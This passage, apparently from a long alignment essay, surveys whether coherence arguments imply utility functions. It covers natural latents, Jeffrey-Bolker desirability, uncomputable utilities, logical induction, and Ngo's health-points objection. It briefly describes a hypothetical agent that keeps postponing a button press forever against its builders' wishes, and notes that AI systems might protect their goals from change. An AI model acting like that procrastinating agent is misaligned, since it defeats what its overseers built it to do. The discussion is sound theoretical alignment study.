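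The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The batches are related only through the bias, so the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

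We can apply this to the diamonds by letting X₁ and X₂ be two grains from different parts of the same stone. We can tell what kind of crystal the stone is from either grain. Suppose that, once we know the kind of crystal, the flaws in one grain give no information about the flaws in the other. The kind of crystal is then a natural latent, and any agent that can explain why the two grains are alike has a variable that determines the kind of crystal.

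Once hexagonal stones turn up, the variable "each atom has four neighbours" is no longer a natural latent on its own. It fails mediation, because a cubic pattern in one grain predicts a cubic pattern in the other. The natural latent now has separate values for cubic and hexagonal stones. The theorem lets Alice be sure that Bob's model distinguishes them, but it doesn't help either agent extend its utility function to the new value. It gives them no reason to assign a hexagonal stone a utility of 1, 0 or anything in between.

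Natural latents also do not always exist. They exist exactly when some quantity that we can read from each part makes the parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* that the guarantee can also fail if Alice and Bob agree only approximately. Suppose a million-bit message goes through a cable. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the two being unrelated. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty.

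Some commenters were not troubled by this. Fifty bits of evidence can overturn a theory, and Alice and Bob have very different theories, so we should expect their concepts to differ. One suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two theories separate and form concepts within each. This seems a good answer for the cable, but it also means that agents whose predictions differ only slightly on a standard measure may still lack a common concept. Anyone relying on shared concepts then needs another way to check for agreement.

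It is also unclear whether the concepts people care about most are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use examples such as gases, dogs and coins, and rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter doubted that "chair" would qualify, because chairs share the function of seating one person rather than a physical structure.

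Another commenter proposed "honesty" as a test. An ant trap deceives ants, but we don't usually call the person who sets it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. A third commenter thought that the word "honesty" implies approval. If so, an agent that doesn't share our approval might have no use for the concept, however well the agent predicts what people say.

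Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out what the words might refer to, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But people have similar brains and senses, and most of these networks learned from text and images that people produced. The evidence therefore supports the claim that such networks share many of our concepts, but it is weaker for a system that learns from very different data.

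*Condensation* (2025), an essay by Demski, presents Sam Eisenstat's theory of which concepts an agent should form. The theory has similar aims to the work on natural latents. *A summary of condensation* explains that such theories are needed because the way we divide a model into concepts often seems to depend on arbitrary details, such as our starting beliefs.

### Grouping states instead

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo's comments on Grace's essay by suggesting a way to keep utility functions without defining them over an agent's internal concepts. He accepted that a utility function that only picks out one exact course of events doesn't look like a goal, but he thought we could exclude such functions by adding structure to the states and actions. For example, we could group states that count as the same into equivalence classes and require the utility function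 to give every state in a class the same number. We would use what we know about how agents think to form the classes.

For the diamond agent, we could group states that contain the same number of diamonds. This excludes utility functions that reward a robot's exact twitches, but we can't form the groups until we decide whether to count hexagonal stones. A state with 80 cubic and 50 hexagonal stones belongs with the 130-diamond states if the translation counts hexagonal stones as diamonds, and with the 80-diamond states if it doesn't.

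Shimi's proposal resembles utility over latent variables. If u gives every state in a group the same number, u depends only on which group the world is in, so we can treat the group's name as a latent variable. The main difference is that Shimi's groups consist of possible states of the world and are chosen by whoever is studying the agent, whereas the agent's own variables may include things that don't exist, such as ghosts. His version is easier to work with, but it may leave out the cases where the agent is most confused about what exists.

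Ngo was sceptical of both versions. He noted that symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligent programs from explicitly written concepts and rules, had also tried to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms, and had "failed badly". He considered the analogy loose and not decisive, but thought Shimi should be able to explain what those researchers got wrong and what Shimi would do differently. Shimi replied that the task might be easier if the aim is only to make sense of behaviour, not to build more capable systems.

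Ngo's warning applies most directly to anyone who hopes to define "diamond", let alone "honesty", by hand. Neural networks have since learned many such concepts from examples, without anyone defining them. We then have to find the concept inside the network, and some researchers train small models called probes to read utilities from a network's internal activity. But if nothing in the network's training depended on whether hexagonal stones count as diamonds, the network may not contain an answer.

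## Utilities over propositions instead of complete world states

A utility function over an agent's latent variables has to assign a number to every complete setting of them. With 50 yes-or-no variables, the household program would have about 10¹⁵ settings to value. But someone deciding whether to make tea thinks about tea, and perhaps about milk, without settling every other question about the world. Jeffrey's decision theory avoids the problem by assigning utilities to propositions, such as "I have tea", which can leave most facts about the world unspecified.

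### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, used Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he called *reductive utility*. The view combines three claims:

1. An agent's beliefs are about *worlds*, which are complete physical configurations of the universe.
2. A utility function from worlds to numbers represents the agent's preferences.
3. This function is computable. Given a world and a margin of error, some program will print a number within that margin of the world's utility and then stop.

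The second claim requires a lot of the utility function. If a world is a list of particles and their positions, and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to calculate how beautiful the world is from that list. The third claim seems reasonable, since an agent apparently has to compute its utility function to use it.

Demski did not recall seeing anyone defend the whole view in writing. He later said that he had merged three separate points into a "false dichotomy" for illustration. The points are that agents can have beliefs about propositions without beliefs about worlds, that they can value propositions directly, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if they do. We can accept some of these without the others.

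### The averaging rule

Jeffrey presented his theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. The theory starts from propositions that the agent can entertain, which it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition that the agent thinks possible has a probability, P, and a *desirability*, des. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

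Suppose a guest is waiting to see what the host will bring. The guest gives tea a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10, and coffee a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 2. Then

des(tea or coffee) = (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 3.2 / 0.4 = 8.

The result is closer to 10 than to 2 because tea is three times as likely. We can also use the rule to split a proposition. Suppose hot tea has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 12, and cold tea has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 6. Tea as a whole still has a desirability of (2.4 + 0.6) / 0.3 = 10.

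In the usual theory, outcomes have utilities and uncertain options have expected utilities. Jeffrey's theory uses desirability for both, because what looks like an outcome may itself be uncertain. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning.

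Bolker's theorem gives conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented by probabilities and desirabilities. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms. One of these, *averaging*, requires "A or B" to rank strictly between A and B if the agent prefers one to the other, and equal to both if it is indifferent between them. This is weaker than the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, because we cannot choose the proportions in which to mix A and B, which are fixed by the probabilities the agent already gives them.

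*Impartiality* is an axiom about a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are equally likely. Suppose juice and milk both have a desirability of 5, and water has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 0. If juice and milk each have a probability of 0.1, then "juice or water" and "milk or water" both have a desirability of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7. But if milk has a probability of 0.3, the desirability of "milk or water" is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. So the guest is indifferent between the two combinations only if juice and milk are equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer with any third drink that isn't exactly as desirable as the other two. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

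These axioms don't repair the coherence argument. They assume completeness, so they give an agent with preferential gaps no reason to fill them. They also don't restrict what an agent can find desirable. The twitching robot could assign the highest desirability to "my next twitch is to the left", so Shah's objection would still apply.

### Actions as propositions

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's own actions are also propositions, different from the rest only because the agent can make them true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents this as an advantage for describing agents that are part of the world they think about. In Savage's theory, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to its own actions. It must also have preferences about every way of matching outcomes to states, including a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's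 agent can ignore combinations that it thinks are impossible.

But the desirability of an action measures how good it would be to learn that one was going to do it, which can differ from how good its effects would be. Broome illustrates this with twins who must each choose, separately, whether to act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you care only about your own payoff and are 90% sure that your twin will choose as you do. Then

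des(I am nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

des(I am nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

Yet your choice has no effect on your twin's, and you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does. Broome thinks this makes the theory doubtful as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of value, since it would be good news that you were going to be nice. We can also keep Jeffrey's propositions but use a different rule for choosing that considers only what an action causes.

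### Splitting without end

The guest can go on dividing up the possibilities. Hot tea may come with or without milk, and in a blue cup or a white one. We can divide any description further by imagining a coin toss and adding whether it lands heads or tails. Bolker assumed that the propositions are *atomless*, which means that every possible proposition divides into narrower possible ones. Since no proposition is the narrowest, none describes a complete world.

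On the reductive view, we find the value of tea by assigning utilities to complete worlds and averaging them. Jeffrey's guest needs only mutually consistent values for tea, hot tea and so on. Complete worlds may not even have utilities. Suppose the guest thinks only about finite numbers of coin tosses, and values each situation at 10, plus 1 for every head and minus 1 for every tail. After one head the value is 11, after one tail it is 9, and these average to 10. The same holds after any number of tosses, so the averaging rule never fails. But if the tosses went on forever, the total would almost certainly never settle on a number that could be the utility of the whole sequence.

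Bolker's full axioms rule out this example, because they also require finite values for propositions that combine infinitely many others. In the standard case, the propositions are sets of worlds and their desirabilities come from a utility function over those worlds. Bolker notes in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that we can then recover that function from the probabilities and desirabilities, roughly by looking at the desirabilities of ever narrower propositions around a world. Jeffrey's theory therefore shows only that an agent can have coherent preferences without utilities over worlds, not that such utilities are impossible.

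### What preferences leave open

The drawback of this flexibility is that two agents can have the same preferences but different probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose a gardener gives rain tonight a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, and a dry night a desirability of −1. A second gardener gives rain a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and a dry night a desirability of −2. The table shows that they rank every proposition in the same order, even if we split rain into heavy and light.

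| Proposition | First gardener: P | First gardener: des | Second gardener: P | Second gardener: des |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Light rain | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Rain or dry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy rain or dry | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.7 | −0.14 |
| Light rain or dry | 0.75 | −0.53 | 0.55 | −0.73 |
| Dry | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

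The gardeners disagree even about which outcomes are more likely. The first thinks a dry night is more likely than light rain, and the second thinks it is less likely. But for each proposition, probability times desirability is the same for both gardeners. For rain, this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. When the second gardener gives a proposition a higher probability than the first does, its desirability for the second gardener is closer to zero, which keeps the product the same.

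Bolker proved that the same preferences fit a new set of probabilities and desirabilities, P′ and des′, exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

P′(X) = P(X) × [c × des(X) + d]

des′(X) = [a × des(X) + b] / [c × des(X) + d].

The numbers must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is above 0, which keeps the ranking in the same order.
- c × des(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
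- c × des(X) + d is above 0 for every possible X, so no possible proposition gets a probability of zero or less.

For the gardeners, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. If c is 0, d must be 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the scale and zero point of desirability can change. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem permits only these changes.

Suppose that, however finely we split the first gardener's propositions, their desirabilities stay between −1 and 1.6, with both values reached. The third condition then allows any c strictly between −0.625 and 1. Since P′(rain) = 0.5 × (c + 1), the gardener's preferences are compatible with any chance of rain above 18.75% and below 100%.

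The freedom disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then c must be 0, because a positive c would give a negative probability to a sufficiently bad proposition, and a negative c would do the same to a sufficiently good one. Other theories fix the probabilities by considering more choices. Savage's, for example, uses the gardener's choices between bets on the weather. Jeffrey avoided such gambles because setting one up may require changing what causes what, such as making a coin toss decide tomorrow's weather.

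If preferences are our only evidence about what people believe, Jeffrey's theory may leave us unable to tell whether someone thinks rain more likely than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, this may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce does not see this limitation as a defect, because he doesn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine beliefs. He suggests adding conditions on the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley instead adds propositions of the form "if A, then B", and proves that preferences about these are enough to fix the probabilities.

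We might still be able to distinguish the two gardeners by evidence other than their ranking, such as how they change their forecasts when the barometer falls. Jeffrey's theory therefore fits the view that preferences and beliefs are internal states better than the view that they are only patterns in choices.

### The button that can always wait

Demski's main objection to computable utility functions is an example based on the *procrastination paradox*. An agent gets 10 points if it pushes a button on some day and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push.

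A program that computes the utility of such a world can print 10 and stop as soon as it reads a 1. But if the string contains only zeros, the program has no right place to stop. If it stops after a thousand zeros and prints −10, it will also print −10 for a world in which the agent first pushes the button on day 1,001, where the right answer is 10. If it keeps reading, it never gives an answer. So no program can compute this utility function, even though the preference can be described in one sentence.

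The same reasoning applies to any utility function that depends on whether something *ever* happens, if the difference in value stays large however late it happens. Wanting a species never to die out is one such preference. But if the value of pushing the button halved each day, and never pushing it were worth 0, a program could stop once the remaining days could no longer make a noticeable difference.

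We could try to avoid the problem by describing the worlds differently, for example by adding a digit at the front of each string to record whether the agent ever pushes the button. The program would then need to read only that digit. But some strings, such as a 1 followed by endless zeros, would not describe any world, and no program could identify all of them in a finite time.

If the agent values propositions, it needs only a probability for "I will push the button at some point" and doesn't have to read the whole string. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never pushes the button, 1/4 that it pushes it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a push, its probability of ever pushing is 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ), and the desirability of its situation is 20 times this probability, minus 10.

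| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The agent can calculate every number in the table. Since pushing the button now is worth 10, it pushes on the first day. Demski's example shows that desirabilities can be easy to compute even when no program can compute the utility function over worlds. He did not claim to have solved the procrastination paradox, which is about whether an agent can trust its own future behaviour.

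However, this depends on the agent's beliefs. A review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, apparently by Vanessa Kosoy, gives a counterexample. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing a coin for each binary digit, and a push happens on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The agent can calculate the chance of a push on any day by running all the programs that could have stopped by then. But the chance that a push *ever* happens is the chance that a random program ever stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The desirability of the agent's situation is therefore uncomputable too.

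The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions at all, and thought researchers should first understand agents with computable ones. That order of study is reasonable, but if some people care whether a species ever dies out, a theory that allows only computable utility functions over worlds has to replace that preference with a different one, such as one that gives less weight to later centuries.

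### Where the propositions come from

The reviewer agreed with Demski that preferences should not have to be about physical configurations, because the agent would have to revise them whenever its theory of physics changed, but thought Jeffrey and Bolker offered only a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how desirable each one is given what the agent observes. It would also need theorems showing that agents built this way behave well.

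Some observations are easy to handle. If the guest learns that the kettle is broken, hot tea is no longer possible, so the desirability of tea falls from 10 to 6, the value of cold tea. The guest already had a proposition for cold tea. It is less clear what should happen if the guest learns for the first time that tea can be black or green. Suppose the guest gives black tea a probability of 0.2 and green tea a probability of 0.1. To keep the value of tea at 10, the new desirabilities must satisfy

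0.2 × des(black) + 0.1 × des(green) = 3.

Black and green tea could both be worth 10, or black tea could be worth 15 and green tea nothing. As with the hexagonal diamonds, coherence does not determine which, and the averaging rule gives the guest no reason to keep valuing tea at 10.

According to the review, we also don't have to give up utility functions to solve the problem. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes agents whose hypotheses cover both computations and physical states. Each hypothesis can describe the physical states in its own terms. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. An agent's utility function can depend on those computations, so the function keeps its meaning when the agent changes its theory of physics.

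"Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent can be uncertain about the probabilities themselves. In the simplest version, it considers a range of probabilities and judges each action by the worst expected utility in that range. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Sowing seeds is worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so its worst expected utility is 3. Buying grown plants is worth 4 in any weather. The agent therefore buys the plants, even though sowing would have an expected utility of 5 if the chance of rain were 0.5.

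This approach keeps the utility function but gives up ordinary expected utility. An agent that guards against the worst case prefers well-established odds to unknown ones, which makes it vulnerable to Elga and Gustafsson's money pump unless it can stick to a plan it made in advance. The review also mentions a difficulty with the *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations can never make things worse. Most people would disagree if one of those computations were a detailed simulation of someone suffering. So the theory is evidence that a utility function can still apply when an agent's theory of physics changes, but it doesn't yet accommodate everything people care about.

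### Logical induction

Demski preferred to base his account on *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. But a real agent may need a long calculation to find out whether a large number is prime, and it needs some degree of confidence in the meantime. Logical induction lets the agent revise that confidence in any way, as long as no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits by betting at the agent's odds while risking only a limited amount.

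If we treat utility as another quantity that the agent is uncertain about, we can apply the same test to desirabilities. Suppose the guest values hot tea at 12 and cold tea at 6, with the same probabilities as before, but carelessly values tea at 9. Imagine contracts that pay out the guest's actual utility if a given proposition is true, and nothing otherwise. The guest's price for each is the probability times the desirability:

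- tea: 0.3 × 9 = 2.7
- hot tea: 0.2 × 12 = 2.4
- cold tea: 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

A trader can buy the tea contract from the guest for 2.7 and sell the other two to the guest for 3.0 in total. Whatever happens, the payments on the contracts cancel out, and the trader keeps 0.3. The guest may make such mistakes for a while, but if it made them forever, the trader's profits would have no limit. The guest therefore has to make its values consistent over time, which it can do by thinking as well as by observing, and it never needs a finished utility function.

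This would supply part of what the reviewer found missing, because it gives a standard for revising desirabilities. But Demski's essay only sketches the idea, and the reviewer was not convinced it would work. Logical induction is also not guaranteed to reach the truth about questions no program can settle, such as whether an agent will procrastinate forever.

Suppose the reward for pushing the button starts at 10 and doubles every day, while never pushing it still costs 10. On the first day, the agent can have 10 now or at least 20 if it pushes later. If p is its probability of pushing eventually, waiting is better when

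20p − 10 × (1 − p) > 10, which means that p is above 2/3.

The required confidence falls as the reward grows. An agent that is always 70% sure it will eventually push the button will therefore wait every day and never push it. No day's observations can prove it wrong, since it could always push the button tomorrow. Demski accepts that such an agent may be coherent, but the people who built it might strongly object. He treats finding feedback that prevents this mistake as an alignment problem.

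## The objection that utility is undefined at the level of an agent's mechanisms

Jeffrey's theory changes what utilities attach to, but it still sums up what an agent wants in numbers. Ngo doubts that we can learn how an agent works from such numbers, whatever we attach them to. He made this point in 2021 with an analogy from video games.

### Health points and livers

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Ngo drew an analogy with the health points that characters have in many games. Injuries reduce a character's health points, and a character with none left dies. We could prove theorems about health points in these games, for example that having more is always good. Ngo asked whether it follows that more health points are good for real people. Someone might argue that people must have something similar, since enough damage kills us. A critic might object that this only redescribes when people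 die. The defender could then say that health points are an internal feature of people, a tendency to die in a range of circumstances. That reply is a parody of Grace's suggestion about what makes part of an agent a preference.

Ngo called the analogy exaggerated, but he thinks expected utility is similar in that it is interesting in some formal settings and clearly related to something important, though nobody yet understands the relation well. He also thinks people who say "maximising expected utility" when they mean "pursuing goals" make their arguments look stronger than they are.

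Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, liked the analogy but drew a different lesson from it. He imagined a proof that the best way to do triage (deciding whom to treat first) is to give each patient a number of health points. Patients very probably die when they reach zero, and similar injuries remove similar numbers of points from different people, so a bullet in the thigh removes 5 points from anyone. Kokotajlo thought such a proof would be a massive step forward, even if it took the notion of damage for granted.

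Suppose one patient has 12 points and is losing 3 an hour, and another has 10 and is losing 2. The first has four hours to live and the second has five. A doctor who can treat only one at a time can work out from these numbers, without knowing anything about organs, that the first patient should be treated first.

Ngo agreed that health points would be great if they helped doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. But he expected things to go badly if doctors used health points to design an artificial liver, because aiming for "the most health points possible" would make it harder to understand what a healthy liver looks like in terms of cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. He said health points are not well defined "at that level of resolution".

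A real liver breaks down poisons and makes proteins that help blood clot. If one artificial liver is better at the first job and another at the second, which one helps more depends on whether the patient is poisoned or bleeding, so neither liver has a number of health points of its own. Ngo thinks that to understand goals we similarly have to talk about concepts, instincts and desires, and what each does in an agent's thinking.

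### What the objection claims

We can set out the objection as four premises.

1. Coherence arguments show at most that some utility function fits an agent's choices.
2. Very different mechanisms can produce choices that fit the same utility function.
3. We know of no general laws that tell us what mechanisms an agent has, given its utility function.
4. To design an advanced AI, or to predict what it will do in situations unlike those we have seen, we need to know about its mechanisms.

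If all four premises are true, coherence arguments are little help in designing such systems or predicting what they will do in new situations. Kokotajlo's triage example counts against the fourth, since some useful predictions require no knowledge of mechanisms. But most of the disagreement is about the third.

"Resolution" could also mean several things, and utility runs into a different problem with each.

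| What we describe more finely | Coarse description | Fine description | Problem for utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The program has an apple | It has an apple after refusing a pear | Every behaviour maximises some utility function |
| The world | The stone is a diamond | The stone is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms | The old utility function may not cover the new description |
| The agent's workings | The program chose the apple | Certain stored numbers and rules led it to choose the apple | The parts may have no utilities |

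Ngo's objection is about the agent's internal workings, which are easy to confuse with how we describe the world. In one online discussion of utility functions, a participant argued that agents should not be designed to think in terms of the world's state at a single moment because, given relativity, this makes restrictive assumptions about time. Another replied that if an agent does think in terms of states, our account of its goals should use states too, whatever physics is like. This reply was about the agent's workings, and we can't infer from relativity how those are organised.

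### Temperature and engines

A single gas molecule has a speed but no temperature. Engineers still use temperature to design engines, so a quantity can be very useful for building a system even when it is undefined for the system's parts.

They can do this because they know laws that connect temperature to other things. In a simple gas, the average energy of the molecules' motion is proportional to the temperature above absolute zero. If we heat a sealed container from 300 to 600 kelvin, the average energy doubles and so does the pressure, which tells us how strong the walls must be. Another law limits how much of the heat from a hot source any engine can turn into work:

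maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot = 1 − 300/600 = 50%.

The limit is the same for pistons, turbines and engines nobody has invented yet.

To answer Ngo, we would need comparable laws for utility. Training by reward provides one connection between utility and a network's mechanisms, since it adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the average score. But that effect depends on all the other parameters, and training can improve the network without anyone learning what a given part does.

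Natural selection produced livers in much the same way, by favouring animals that survived and reproduced, without anyone having to understand metabolic pathways. So optimising for an overall score can produce a working organ, but knowing the score doesn't tell us how the organ works. When someone suggested that the successes of reinforcement learning count as predictions of expected utility theory, Ngo found the example helpful but said he would need to think much more about how far it supports Yudkowsky's uses of the theory.

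Another possible connection comes from treating a preference as a fact about how an agent deliberates. One commenter proposed that preferring A to B means switching from B to A while making up one's mind. Suppose the household program with circular preferences is about to choose an apple. It switches to a quince, then to a pear, then back to the apple, and could continue this way forever. It loses thinking time instead of money, and no trader is involved. The commenter suggested that the program should treat the three fruits as equally good and look for something better than all of them.

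This links coherence to a mechanism, but only in agents that decide by repeatedly comparing a provisional choice with alternatives. Even in those agents, a rule to stop after ten comparisons would end the loop without removing the circular preferences. Both of these connections depend on how the agent was built or trained, whereas the efficiency limit applies to every heat engine.

### A planner and a set of reflexes

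Suppose two programs buy fruit at the same stall. The planner stores a number for each fruit (apple 1, pear 0.7, quince 0) and a model of where fruit is sold, and it chooses the errand with the highest expected utility. The reflex program has only three rules:

- If the stall has apples, buy one.
- If it has no apples but has pears, buy a pear.
- If it has only quinces, buy a quince.

For 100 mornings they make exactly the same choices, and the planner's utility function fits both programs perfectly.

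The next morning the stall has pears but no apples, and a sign says the bakery is selling apples. The planner assigns a 90% probability to the bakery still having some. Coming home with nothing has a utility of 0, so going to the bakery has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. That is better than the 0.7 it would get from a pear, so the planner goes to the bakery, while the reflex program buys a pear.

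We could not have learned from the first 100 mornings which program we were watching. Both descriptions predict every choice on those mornings with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the choices don't change the odds between them. If we initially thought the two equally likely, we should still have given the trip to the bakery a 50% chance. To do better, we would have to look inside the program or test it with a sign.

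We can still find a utility function that fits the reflex program after seeing its choice. If we subtract 0.3 for visiting the bakery, the trip is worth only 0.6 and the pear is the better choice. But nothing in the first 100 mornings supported this penalty, and the next unfamiliar sign may require another adjustment.

We also can't assume that pressure towards coherence would favour the planner. *Agency and Coherence* describes replicators, things that copy themselves, that have only reflexes. Those whose reflexes never undo each other's effects are more likely to reach situations that help them make copies, so selection favours them even though they never plan. Once coherent agents are common, the pressure on the rest increases, because lifeless surroundings, unlike other agents, expose a weakness only by chance.

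A better argument for expecting planners is that reflexes need a new rule for each new kind of situation, while a planner can keep the same utilities and update its model. A participant in the discussion about relativity thought that simple goals and a simple picture of the world predict people's behaviour better than simple rules do, at least when people have time to think about something unusual. They expected the same of very capable AI systems, but were not sure what argument would show this, and did not think the usual coherence arguments would.

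Even if that is right, the planner need not have a finished utility function. As *another argument against maximizer centric alignment* points out, the claim that an AI will have an explicit utility function from the moment someone switches it on is a further one, and it would rule out an AI that gradually learns what people value.

Shimi's suggestion to consider only meaningful utility functions doesn't solve this problem. A function that ranks apples above pears is as meaningful as any, and it fits both programs. Shimi thought the main mistake was treating every utility function as equally meaningful, but Ngo replied that this was not his view. He thinks utility functions are a bad abstraction for reasoning about advanced AI, just as health points are a bad abstraction for reasoning about livers. Shimi's restriction therefore works better as a response to Shah's twitching robot example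 than to Ngo's objection.

### Stored values that must agree with one another

Some programs do contain numbers that represent how good their options are. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that expected utility theory applies to these numbers. A *cache* is a store of results that a program keeps to avoid recalculating them. Suppose a program caches the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and we find the successive entries 3, 5 and 11. We can tell that at least one of these entries is wrong without looking at the rest of the cache.

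He applies the same idea to a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1.

An operation does nothing if its result would fall outside the range. Only the final number earns points.

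To play well, a program can store V(s, t), the best final score it can still reach from the number s at time t. The stored values must satisfy the same equation as in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about final states:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), taking the highest value over the numbers s′ that it can reach in one turn.

This is a form of the *Bellman equation*, which is widely used in reinforcement learning. Suppose the score is simply the final number. With one turn left, some of the correct entries are:

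| Number held | Possible final numbers | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 14, 11, 6 | 14 |
| 23 | 23, 25, 22, 70 | 70 |
| 24 | 24, 26, 23, 12 | 26 |
| 26 | 26, 28, 25, 13 | 28 |

A program that holds 24 with two turns left can move to any of four numbers. It should subtract 1 to get 23, then use its last turn to multiply by 3 and add 1, finishing with 70. If someone changes the entry for 23 from 70 to 25, the program will move to 26 and finish with 28. We can find the error by checking that one entry against the four scores it depends on.

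If we wanted the lowest final number instead, the entries would be different but would have to satisfy the same equation. Wentworth concludes that these conditions depend on the environment and not on the agent's goal. We can therefore check a program's stored values for consistency without knowing the program's goal.

Wentworth adds that if the values fail the check, the program doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes. This is slightly too strong, because if the entry for 23 were 69 instead of 70, the equation would fail but the program would make all the same choices. An error matters only if it changes which option ranks highest. He also considers policies without stored values, for which he relies on circular choices, which do change the ranking.

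As with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, rewards along the way can explain away an error. If tripling 23 on the last turn carries a reward of −45 points, then finishing with 70 that way is worth only 25, and 25 is the correct entry. Wentworth therefore restricts the argument to long-range planning. One commenter thought this left out people such as Bob, who is neither a pure long-range planner nor a rock, since he wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably at every step.

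Another commenter pointed out that the check can be uninformative for language models. If each state is the text so far, no two routes lead to the same state, and in that case Wentworth and Lorell's theorem rules nothing out. The check could be informative only if we described the states more coarsely, for instance by what the text means, and nobody in the discussion had a settled way to do this.

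*Coherence of Caches and Agents* partly answers Ngo. In a program that chooses by stored values, we can use utility theory to work out how those values should be related and to find mistakes in them. But the equation assumes a list of states, without explaining how the program comes to recognise a 23 or an apple, and the reflex program has no stored values to check. One reader conjectured that inconsistent values would show up as wasted energy, much as friction does in an engine. A law like that would make the comparison with temperature much closer. The reply was that the idea was ripe for more realistic theorems, so for now it remains a conjecture.

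### Agents made of agents

People who agree that utility is a poor description of cognition may still use it because they have nothing else as precise. In the discussion about relativity, one participant said that utility theory wins by default because no competing formal theory of goals has been found. Another replied that behaviourism was more formal than everyday psychology but less correct. Behaviourism contributed a lot to reinforcement learning, but relying on it as the main way of understanding people would have been a mistake.

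Ngo has since proposed an alternative called *coalitional agency*. He introduced it in *Coalitional agency*, where he considered whether AI systems might protect their existing goals from collapsing into one simple goal. In 2025 he developed the idea into a sketch of a general theory in which an agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and these consist of still smaller ones. Marvin Minsky proposed something similar in *The Society of Mind* in 1986. Ngo wants the theory to be *scale-free*, meaning that it applies equally to the parts of a mind, to whole people, and to companies and countries.

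He starts with what happens when two expected utility maximisers merge. Under some standard assumptions, the result must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 cakes to share, and each values cakes in proportion to how many they get. If Alice gets a cakes and her weight is w, the merged agent maximises

w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a).

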